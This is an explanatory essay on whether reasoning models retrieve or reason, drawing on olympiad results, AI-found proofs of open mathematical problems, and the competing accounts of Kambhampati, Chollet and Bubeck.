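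In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues changed 279 hard contest questions so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some models applied the original method anyway. They retrieved a technique without checking that it fit, which is good evidence for a weak form of the approximate retrieval view. But the changes may also have made some problems harder, even for people, which could explain part of the drop. These models are also older than the systems that reached gold-medal scores.

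### Does recombining known techniques count as retrieval?

A model can't have memorized the solution to a new olympiad problem, but it may still use techniques it remembers. In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model absorbs enough examples of what steps look like to imitate them while "stitching together" a plausible result, which someone can then verify. He placed this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

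A proof that combines known techniques in a new way counts as retrieval for Kambhampati but as reasoning for Chollet, because it meets Chollet's stricter definition of reasoning, which is assembling a new program from old pieces. Chollet accepted that even this requires building blocks from memory.

The hard part is choosing and ordering the techniques. If a contestant knows 200 techniques and a proof needs five in the right order, there are 200⁵, or 320 billion, possible sequences, and remembering the techniques is not enough to identify one that works. A defender of the retrieval view would point out that similar past problems narrow the choice. But they also narrow it for human contestants, who prepare by studying those problems. If choosing the right combination still counts as retrieval, then so does most of what gold medallists do.

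The proofs themselves give some evidence about the retrieval view. On the 2025 geometry problem, DeepMind's system gave the kind of classical argument the setters probably wanted, while OpenAI's converted the figure into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. Converting geometry to algebra is a standard technique, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes language models as typically tending to use low-level calculation rather than anything people would call creativity. But the model still had to do the calculation for a new figure. A solver with a 1% chance of error on each line would complete 300 lines correctly only about 5% of the time. Blending remembered solutions is unlikely to be accurate enough to do this, though a reliable stored procedure could be.

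### The verdict on olympiad proofs

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were far from rigorous olympiad reasoning. This was true of the models of spring 2025 but stopped being true about four months later. Van Doorn suggested that such reasoning needs a trusted verifier. That did not hold at this level either, since both 2025 gold-level systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, a possibility he had allowed for. The later systems that grade their own proofs also lack a sound verifier.

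Chollet's 2024 claim that language models could not assemble a new method from known pieces was also true of the models available then, but not of the gold-level systems, at least on easy and medium problems. Kambhampati's description of models as "stitching together" techniques is compatible with any score from 0 to 42, so the scores cannot test it. To make it testable, he would have to say in advance which new problems a model that stitches techniques together cannot solve.

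## Open problems in mathematics

Unlike an olympiad problem, an open problem has no known solution that a model could have memorised. The strongest sceptical claim about such problems is that a system that only recombines its training data cannot produce original mathematics. The argument assumes that specialists know the literature on their problem, so one of them would already have solved it if combining published ideas were enough. On that assumption, the solution must need an idea that no text contains.

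A model that solves an open problem may still have relied on retrieval. Even without a stored solution, it can retrieve lemmas, methods and analogies, and for some problems those may be enough. Specialists can miss such solutions because nobody has read all of mathematics and because they skip combinations that seem hopeless.

Chollet came close to the strong claim in 2024, when he said that language models could not assemble a new program from old pieces. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, also had doubts about generative AI. He had worked for several weeks on how to split the edges of a certain network into three loops that each visit every point. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem in 2026. Knuth wrote that he might have to revise his views, according to the news site Aigazine.

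Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, had a narrower expectation. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes his account, along with reactions from eight other mathematicians and a simplified version of an AI proof. Gowers first misheard the news and thought OpenAI's model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it.

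### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance became the unit. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, because either number in each sum can be the horizontal step, with the other as the vertical step, and each step can go in either direction. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes the unit gives about 8n pairs.

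Larger numbers with more such sums give more pairs, but the number of partners per point still grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this limit holds for every arrangement. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

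The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system, the prime 5 splits into the factors (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i. These are two of the 16 steps of length √65. Erdős stayed in this number system and got more steps by using more primes. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems, called number fields. In each new field, the same primes split into more factors, which can be combined in more ways.

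Suppose that f measures the size of the number field, and that the construction uses about A^f points, each with about B^f partners at distance 1, where A and B are constants and B is greater than 1. If n is the number of points, each point has about n^(log B / log A) partners, and the exponent stays the same as f grows. Erdős had thought a fixed positive exponent impossible. The exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the version by Alon and colleagues, but Sawin (2026) raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.

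### What the model could have retrieved

Nearly all the ingredients of the argument had already been published. Alon and colleagues trace it to three earlier groups of papers, including the theorem of Golod and Shafarevich that supplies the infinite sequence of fields. Other researchers had already used such sequences to pack spheres and design codes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". A columnist for the Mathematical Association of America credited the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and making the effort to apply known approaches until one worked. The columnist added that a graduate student who had done the same would be a celebrity.

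However, the analogy that a retriever would find first does not work. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and let the set of points grow. Every such field gives the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited size, without success. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The model had to try letting the size grow without encouraging signs, and then choose several other quantities to make the construction work.

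The nine mathematicians disagree about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation, at least with hindsight. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of experts with the right backgrounds could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

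Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hint "Look for a counterexample" is a single bit of information, though a surprising one, since most experts believed the conjecture. He guesses that the proof needs only a few more hints, such as trying number fields of increasing size. He thinks that Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem would have needed many more. Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly", but his measure could turn a vague dispute about originality into a prediction. If models only retrieve and recombine, they should solve problems that need few hints and fail on those that need many.

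According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose one, with no special training for mathematics and no software to organise its search. The company tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the proof in a single attempt, and people then used another OpenAI system to improve the presentation.

Two other models have since reached similar ideas. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, working together for 15 rounds without internet access, arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's solution. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months before OpenAI's announcement, so the model was probably not trained on the proof. But the researchers who ran the system knew that a counterexample existed, which may have affected how they set up the task. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* also discusses a separate construction by Anthropic's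 Claude Mythos, which does not use the infinite sequences of fields and would need them to match OpenAI's full result.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

Gowers's distinction between counterexamples and proofs did not separate the work of models from that of mathematicians for long. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. Most reports called the conjecture 50 years old, but *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte that makes it at least 80.

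A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two, and no cycle can include one. The conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. If the graph can be drawn on paper without edges crossing, the boundaries of the regions usually provide the list, because each edge borders two regions. The difficult cases are graphs that can't be drawn this way.

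OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is less than three pages long. Earlier work had shown that the conjecture only needs to be proved for graphs in which three edges meet at every point. A theorem from the 1970s gives each edge of such a graph a label of three bits, not all zero, so that in the labels of the edges meeting at any point, each of the three positions contains an even number of ones.

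The new proof replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings that differ exactly where the label has a one. At every point, each string must appear in two of the three pairs or in none. At a single point this is easy:

| Edge | Label | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | 001 | 000 and 001 |
| Second | 010 | 001 and 011 |
| Third | 011 | 000 and 011 |

Each of the strings 000, 001 and 011 appears twice. If the pairs follow this pattern at every point, then each point has either two edges whose pairs contain 000 or none, so those edges form closed loops. The same is true of the other seven strings. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies on exactly two loops, and the loops are the required list.

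The difficulty is that the two ends of an edge may require different pairs. Flipping the same bits in all the strings at a point preserves the pattern there, so the proof needs a set of flips that makes the two ends of every edge agree. Finding one means solving a system of linear equations in bits, which has a solution unless some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. The proof shows that this never happens, because the terms that could produce a 1 come in twos, one from each end of an edge, and cancel.

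### A 1980s proof, found in 2026

In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, Bloom says the proof is "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not cite, and assumes that such work strongly influenced the model. He suggests, plausibly, that a mathematician might have missed the proof by trying the natural labelling, finding that the linear algebra failed, and giving up, whereas the model kept trying small variations.

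Of the famous results, this one probably best supports the retrieval view. The theorem about labels, the reduction to three edges per point and the general strategy were all available to retrieve. But as far as anyone knows, the particular choice of pairs that makes the equations solvable was new, and so was the argument that they always have a solution. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects more cases like this. He told Scientific American in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on a problem, so an easy solution goes unnoticed.

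People guided this search more than the one for the unit distance proof. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* instructed the model to assume that the conjecture was true and had a proof. On Gowers's measure, that is the first hint. The model could use up to 64 agents. Most were not to be told which approach looked most promising, and others were to check every proposed proof for errors. The model was not allowed to search the web for a solution. It was also instructed to work for at least eight hours before giving up, but it finished in under one. None of these instructions contains a mathematical idea for the proof, although the prompt's list of mistakes to check for reflects expert knowledge of the problem.

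Anthropic reports that when Claude worked on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in August, it at first treated its own finding sceptically and reached the final result only after some encouraging prompts. The company suggests that the model had learned from its training text how hard open problems are and how limited AI is, which would mean that recalled text was holding it back.

A less famous proof, by an OpenAI model, has a similar mix of old and new. It settles a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen left open in 2016 and discusses in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets further with techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". About a month earlier, Yuen had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Both models could presumably draw on his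 paper and those techniques, so access to the right texts was not enough.

### Two results from December 2026

The two newest results are in areas where a solution requires much more machinery. The first concerns linear operators, rules that move the vectors of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a complex space of finite dimension, every operator maps some line into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, and it helps mathematicians break an operator into simpler parts. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, also has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero vector and the whole space.

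An operator can lack an invariant line and still have a larger invariant subspace. The shift, which turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), maps no line into itself, but it maps the set of sequences that begin with 0 into itself. A counterexample must have no such subspace. Equivalently, if one starts from any nonzero vector and applies the operator repeatedly, linear combinations of the results must come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. A counterexample is hard to build because this must hold for every nonzero starting vector.

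On December 2, Anthropic released a claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which an internal Claude model had built from stacked blocks of shifts. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). Mathematicians had long known counterexamples in Banach spaces, a wider class of spaces in which angles may not be defined. The model could have retrieved those constructions, but for decades nobody had made one work in a Hilbert space.

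Two days later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth in both directions, with no corners or creases. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) explains that the conjecture ruled out "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere by the first standard but not by the second.

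One can show that two spaces differ smoothly by calculating a quantity that no smooth change can alter and getting a different value for each. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, the main paper does this with Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. The paper places surfaces made of parallel, oppositely oriented tori in the new spaces and shows that the resulting algebraic quantities are independent, which distinguishes the spaces from the ordinary sphere. Other papers in the set count solutions to equations for objects called monopoles. The six papers total about 465 pages.

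Khovanov homology was a known tool, so a defender of the retrieval view can again say that the model combined existing methods. But "few ideas and a lot of patience" seems a poor description of two different arguments spanning hundreds of pages. Gowers predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. This problem may be one of them, but specialists will need more than a few days to judge how new the ideas in either December result are. The papers name only OpenAI as author, so it is unclear how much people guided the work.

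### A checker in the search or a check afterwards

All of these proofs passed a check, but that alone does not make them products of a retriever and a verifier, because a check made after the search has ended can only establish whether the model's answer is right. If a proof checker such as Lean is part of the search, however, it tests each attempt and returns the errors, so even an unreliable guesser may succeed, as GPT-4 often did on Blocksworld once a validator checked its plans.

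Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is of the first kind, since Quanta Magazine reports that it relies on Lean. Kambhampati's account predicts successes like these. The unit distance proof is of the second kind. When Quanta asked Bubeck whether Lean had verified the model's results along the way, he replied that the model reasons as a person would, and people don't use Lean when they reason. Mathematicians checked the proof afterwards, including Daniel Litt, who did so at OpenAI's request and soon convinced himself that it was correct.

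The cycle double cover proof falls between the two, but closer to the second. Other agents criticised each attempt, but they were also language models and could be wrong, and the prompt mentions no proof checker. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), which builds on the result, lists a Lean version dated July 9, the same date as the proof.

Lean confirmed the main theorems of the two December results, but it may also have helped in the search. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the two earlier ones about what a model can do without a checker. Three separate checking programs accepted the formal proof about invariant subspaces. For the exotic spheres, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a public build in which Lean accepted the central theorem. That formal proof uses the monopole method instead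 of the main paper's knot theory, so it is more than a translation of the paper's argument into Lean.

The answers to some problems can be checked directly. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that their counterexample was a single formula that fitted into a tweet. Anyone with algebra software can test such a formula, so a system could find one by guessing and checking, without Lean.

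The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that a mathematician who works for Anthropic says he solved it with help from Claude. The claimed proof, which dates from November 2026, is less informative here because a person and a model worked on it together.

A defender of the retrieval view could say that people act as a hidden verifier when they select which proofs to report. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems. Bloom complains that companies report only their successes, and Wood warns that the public does not see how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. This selection makes the models look more reliable than they are, but it cannot explain much of any single proof. Picking the one correct proof out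 of 1,000 attempts supplies about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That could replace a few of Gowers's shorter hints, but not several pages of correct argument, which the model must have written before anyone selected them.

### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians who admire these results still distinguish solving problems from understanding mathematics. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Gowers notes that mathematicians do more than solve problems, and Wood wants the profession to preserve a high level of human understanding as it uses AI more. A critic could therefore object that a solution is worth less if people learn little from it.

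Bloom asks whether the unit distance result taught mathematicians anything about the problem and answers with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but it brought none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. The nine mathematicians and OpenAI's researchers also did much of the explaining by simplifying the argument, finding the earlier work behind it and making the bound explicit.

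This objection has little bearing on retrieval, because it concerns the value of a proof, not how a model found it. Mathematicians could learn a great deal from a retrieved proof, while careful reasoning could produce a proof too long for anyone to learn from. The objection would bear on retrieval if someone showed that models cannot use their own new ideas on other problems. Sawin tried to extend the unit distance construction to two related questions and met serious obstacles in both, so a model's failure on those questions would not show this. Theory may not remain a human speciality, either. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, framing definitions and asking interesting questions.

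### The verdict on original mathematics

The claim that a system which only recombines its training data cannot produce original mathematics has failed, if it covers reasoning models and "original" means settling an open question. The unit distance and cycle double cover proofs are enough to refute it, since neither search is known to have used a proof checker. One can still hold that these models only recombine what they have read, but then recombination can produce original mathematics.

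The results of May and July did not refute a narrower claim, that language models cannot produce the kind of major new idea Gowers had in mind, because both proofs relied on known tools, as Bubeck himself said of the first. The claim has not yet been tested against the December results, because specialists have not had time to judge their novelty. To make it a proper prediction, its defenders would have to name in advance open problems that they think need such an idea, preferably with an estimate of how many hints an expert would need.

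## How proponents explained the reasoning models

Kambhampati and Chollet had to explain why reasoning models succeeded where ordinary language models had failed. Each described a system in which a language model makes guesses and something else checks them. They disagreed about when the checking happens and whether the result still counts as retrieval. Kambhampati developed his explanation from a design his group had published seven months before o1 appeared.

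### LLM-Modulo

The design comes from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues), first released in February 2024. The group thought that people who let language models plan alone expected too much of them, but that people who used them only to translate problems for a conventional planner wasted the models' ability to suggest ideas.

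In LLM-Modulo, the model guesses a plan and a set of critics checks it. Some critics check correctness, such as whether every action is legal or a trip stays within budget. Others, which may be language models, judge style. If all the correctness critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt and the model guesses again. In the Blocksworld problem where C sits on A, for example, the model might begin by picking up A. The validator would report that A has a block on it, and the next guess might move C first.

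People help write down the rules of a domain and clarify what each problem requires, but they take no part in the guessing loop. Someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning themselves. The group compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.

With sound critics, the system never returns an invalid plan, but it returns a valid plan only if the model eventually generates one. Within 15 rounds, such a system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Blocksworld problems with new names. On a set of travel planning problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7% with the best prompting methods. Critics raised the score about sixfold, but only to a few percent.

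The 2024 paper already contained part of the later explanation of reasoning models. It suggested that plans that had passed the critics would make better training data for the model. It also denied that a language model could improve itself by writing plans, judging them and training on the ones it judged to be good. It argued that the model's judgments were unreliable, so an external verifier had to check the plans.

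Another argument from Kambhampati and colleagues applies less well to reasoning models. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. If someone asks whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements, the model can answer "yes" or "no" at once, although no procedure can settle every such question. The group concluded that the model could not be doing principled reasoning on its own. This argument does not apply to a model that first writes thousands of tokens, because it can do more computation on harder questions. The group anticipated this objection in a footnote, saying that step-by-step prompts and training essentially change the prompt or the training.

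### From "approximate reasoner" to "the jury is still out"

When o1 appeared in September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that it was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and put it in a new category, the large reasoning model, rather than calling it a better retriever. They guessed that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to estimate how promising each step in a chain of thought was, and that it might try out several continuations before choosing one. They compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with chains of thought in place of moves. OpenAI had disclosed little about o1, so they presented this explanation as speculation.

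The next month, the group put o1-preview into LLM-Modulo. On the larger Blocksworld problems, a verifier raised its score from about 24% to about 98%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that reasoning models could replace plain language models in LLM-Modulo as "significantly better–but still fallible–generators". The result is useful to anyone who needs valid plans, but it does not show how o1 works, because a verifier would help both a careless reasoner and a retriever that guesses well.

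DeepSeek's January 2025 account of R1 undermined the comparison with AlphaGo, because R1 does no separate search when someone uses it and no verifier checks its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore asked in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (April 2025) whether models like R1 had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They saw some evidence that the gains came from heavy training on the benchmark tasks, but wrote that "the jury is still out".

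They also rejected the idea that R1 adapts its computation to the problem, arguing that its answers vary in length but so did those of the original ChatGPT. This seems too dismissive, because the group's own o1 study had found that o1-preview wrote more intermediate tokens on renamed problems with longer solutions. The extra tokens may not have been useful, but their number depended on the difficulty of the problem.

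Proponents did not reach a verdict, but they proposed a mechanism that they could still call "retrieval". They said that training partly compiles the verifier's signal into the model. In programming, a compiler translates a program once so that the computer need not interpret it again on every run. Similarly, training uses the verifier's signal so that the model can later make better guesses without needing the verifier. They called this "train time LLM-Modulo". They also cited a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the "test" part of generate-and-test into the "generate" part.

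### One success in 20 attempts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, traces the method to earlier work such as STaR, a 2022 technique that trains a model on those of its own explanations that led to correct answers. An example with invented numbers shows how a model that is rarely correct can improve this way.

Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and 1 in 20 attempts is correct overall. In 2,000 of the 20,000 attempts, it writes out the steps, and 820 of those are correct (41%). In the other 18,000, it guesses directly, and 180 of those are correct (1%). The verifier checks only the final answers, so it keeps the 1,000 correct attempts and discards the rest.

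The model wrote out the steps in only 10% of its attempts, but in 82% of those the verifier kept. If developers train the model to imitate the kept attempts, it will write out the steps about 82% of the time, even though the verifier never checked the steps. The model's success rate will rise to 0.82 × 41% + 0.18 × 1%, or about 34%.

The table repeats the calculation for a second round. It also includes double problems, in which the model must solve two such problems correctly. The calculation for these assumes that the model chooses its method again for each half.

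| | Attempts with written steps | Single problems right | Double problems right | Double problems solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| After one round | 82% | 34% | 11% | 91% |
| After two rounds | 99.5% | 41% | 17% | 97% |

At first, the model makes no correct attempt on 95% of the double problems, so the verifier has almost nothing to keep. After one round of training on single problems, the model makes at least one correct attempt on most double problems, so developers can train on those next. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the same progression when they say that each stage of training compiles the signal for longer "inference horizons".

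The success rate on single problems levels off at 41%, because this training only makes the better of two existing habits more common. The rate could rise further only if the model's attempts varied in other useful ways. For example, if the model sometimes rechecked its arithmetic and those attempts succeeded more often, the next round of training would make rechecking more common too.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead of training the model to copy successful attempts, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the two methods are more similar than they seem. They add that developers can train a second model on the first model's verified outputs, and that the second may match or beat the first without any reinforcement learning of its own.

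The example does not show what the model has learned. If every problem is equally hard, the model will have solved about 640 of the 1,000 at least once. A model that had only stored those 640 answers would still get 5% on new problems, while one that had learned to write out steps would get 34%. "Compiling reasoning into retrieval" could describe either model, although only the first is retrieving in Kambhampati's 2023 sense. Telling them apart requires experiments on problems outside the training set.

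### Intermediate tokens as memory aids

If a reasoning model retrieves, its long intermediate text needs some other purpose than working out the answer. In the April 2025 article, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task prompt T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T).

Training teaches the model to write a suitable A. The formula does not require A to make sense to a person. The group points out that researchers have found meaningless strings of tokens that reliably make a model give unwanted answers, so other strings might make it give correct ones. They also suggest having a second model invent a private vocabulary for this purpose.

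The formula also holds if A is an ordinary calculation. Writing "7 × 8 = 56, carry 5" makes the next digit of a long multiplication more predictable because the digit depends on that result. The formula is therefore consistent with intermediate tokens being meaningless, but it is not evidence that they are.

By July 2026, Kambhampati had a more definite hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models still do approximate retrieval, which he considers closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. He compared intermediate tokens to words a person mumbles to jog their memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind. His lab and others have tested this by replacing or deleting some of the intermediate tokens.

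Kambhampati's main reason was that, given how developers train language models, describing the steps of a solution before giving it is much harder for them than guessing the solution. The multiplication results suggest otherwise, because GPT-5 was far more accurate when it wrote thousands of tokens before answering. Kambhampati could correctly reply that the text need not describe what happens inside the model, but a calculation on paper is useful even if it doesn't describe what happened in anyone's head.

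He did not deny that the models work. "We are in wondrous times," he said of the unit distance proof. He attributed some of the best systems' success to ordinary software that guides the model and checks its output, but said he was more interested in explaining models that rely only on their own intermediate tokens.

### Chollet's program search

In his December 2024 post about o3, published by ARC Prize, Chollet still held that plain language models "memorize, fetch, apply" and cannot combine what they have stored into a new program. But he wrote that "the o series of models fixes that".

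According to Chollet, o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program written in ordinary language. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which uses a neural network to focus its search on promising sequences of moves. In o3, the base language model would suggest likely steps and another model would presumably judge the results, though he said he could only speculate about the details.

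In the grid puzzle with one grey cell in each row, such a search might first try a program that gives each row a fixed colour. When that failed on the second example, the search would backtrack and try one that uses the position of the grey cell.

The base model's suggestions keep the search manageable. If a program has five steps and each step could be any of 20 operations, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million programs to try. If the model narrows each step to the three most plausible operations, only 3⁵ = 243 remain.

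Chollet thought o3 used so many tokens because this search had to explore many paths and backtrack. ARC Prize's figures also fit a simpler explanation, that o3 made many separate attempts at each puzzle. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with 6 samples each, and the expensive run used 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples each, which is about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The expensive run therefore seems to have made many more attempts of about the same length instead of searching more deeply in each one. Some search may still have taken place within each sample.

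Chollet also listed two ways in which o3 fell short of the program search he had long recommended. Its programs were instructions in ordinary language, so o3 could not run them and compare the output with the puzzle. Another model had to evaluate them, which might go wrong on unfamiliar problems. This limitation is similar to Kambhampati's complaint about unsound verifiers. Chollet also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

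Later models weakened both objections. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on whether its final answers were correct, although the base model had presumably been trained on many worked solutions. When GPT-6 Astra could run code in ARC-AGI-3, it wrote programs for each game and checked their predictions against what happened, which is much closer to what Chollet originally proposed.

Chollet's later statements were mostly about how much these models could do. On January 6, 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence, meaning an ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and no longer shows "pure memorized skill". He added that passing is little evidence of how intelligent the system is. In the spring 2026 technical report on ARC-AGI-3, he and the other designers accepted that reasoning models could adapt, within limits.

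After Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 in September, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. A model that could only retrieve the nearest stored program should play half-correctly more often, as Opus 4.7 did in the spring when it finished a level on a false theory.

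### Where the two accounts differ

| Date | Kambhampati and his group | Chollet |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Language models do approximate retrieval | They fetch and run stored vector programs |
| February to June 2024 | They cannot plan alone but can guess for a verifier | They cannot assemble new programs |
| September to December 2024 | o1 seems to be an "approximate reasoner" | o3 can recombine what it knows into new programs |
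| January to April 2025 | Training compiles reasoning into retrieval, but "the jury is still out" | Passing ARC-AGI-1 takes some fluid intelligence |
| Spring 2026 | | Reasoning models adapt, within the limits of their knowledge and training |
| July to September 2026 | The process is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning | Progress is twice as fast as predicted |

In late 2024 Chollet and Kambhampati explained the new models in very similar ways. Kambhampati's group guessed that o1 tried out continuations as AlphaGo does, which is almost the search that Chollet described three months later. Both men treated the new models as an exception to what they had said about the old ones. Chollet still holds that the retrieval view is true of plain models but does not cover o3. Kambhampati dropped the exception after DeepSeek explained R1, and extended the retrieval view to reasoning models.

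R1 counts against Chollet's claim that o3's gains proved that "architecture is everything". He wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same results from GPT-4. But R1 has the architecture of a plain language model, and it nearly matched o1-preview on ordinary Blocksworld problems. On that task at least, a change in training was enough to produce the gains. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3 involved anything more than that.

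The accounts also differ on when the important work happens. Kambhampati says it happens mostly in training, when the verifier sorts good attempts from bad ones, and that the finished model guesses well as a result. His account explains why reasoning models improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Chollet says it happens when the model is given a new problem and builds a program for it. His account better explains how a model could master a game whose rules were not in its training data.

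These explanations are compatible, since training with a verifier could teach a model to search. Chollet came close to combining them in 2026, when he accepted that the models adapt but tied this ability to fields with checkable answers. Kambhampati could accept the combination too, but he would then have to explain why a learned search is still retrieval.

### Bubeck's opposing view

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the retrieval account. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". On this view, the intermediate tokens are the reasoning, and there is no hidden retrieval process to explain. He invited people to read the chain of thought, which he said OpenAI had released.

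OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of Codex, another of its models. The company has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. A rewritten summary can show that the argument makes sense, but not that the model reached it in that way. For now, outsiders cannot check either Bubeck's claim or Kambhampati's on the model that produced the proof.

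Bubeck also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain away their successes. That is reasonable for someone who wants new mathematics, since people can check a proof however the model found it. Melanie Mitchell, whose group studied shortcuts on ARC-style puzzles, agrees that a correct answer can be enough where results are easy to verify. But she told Quanta that people also want a model to be right for the right reason, so that they can trust it in fields where nobody can easily check the answer. If Kambhampati is right, the gains from training with a verifier should be weakest in those fields, whereas a model that reasons as people do should transfer more of its skill to them.

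## Tests of the retrieval-plus-verifier account

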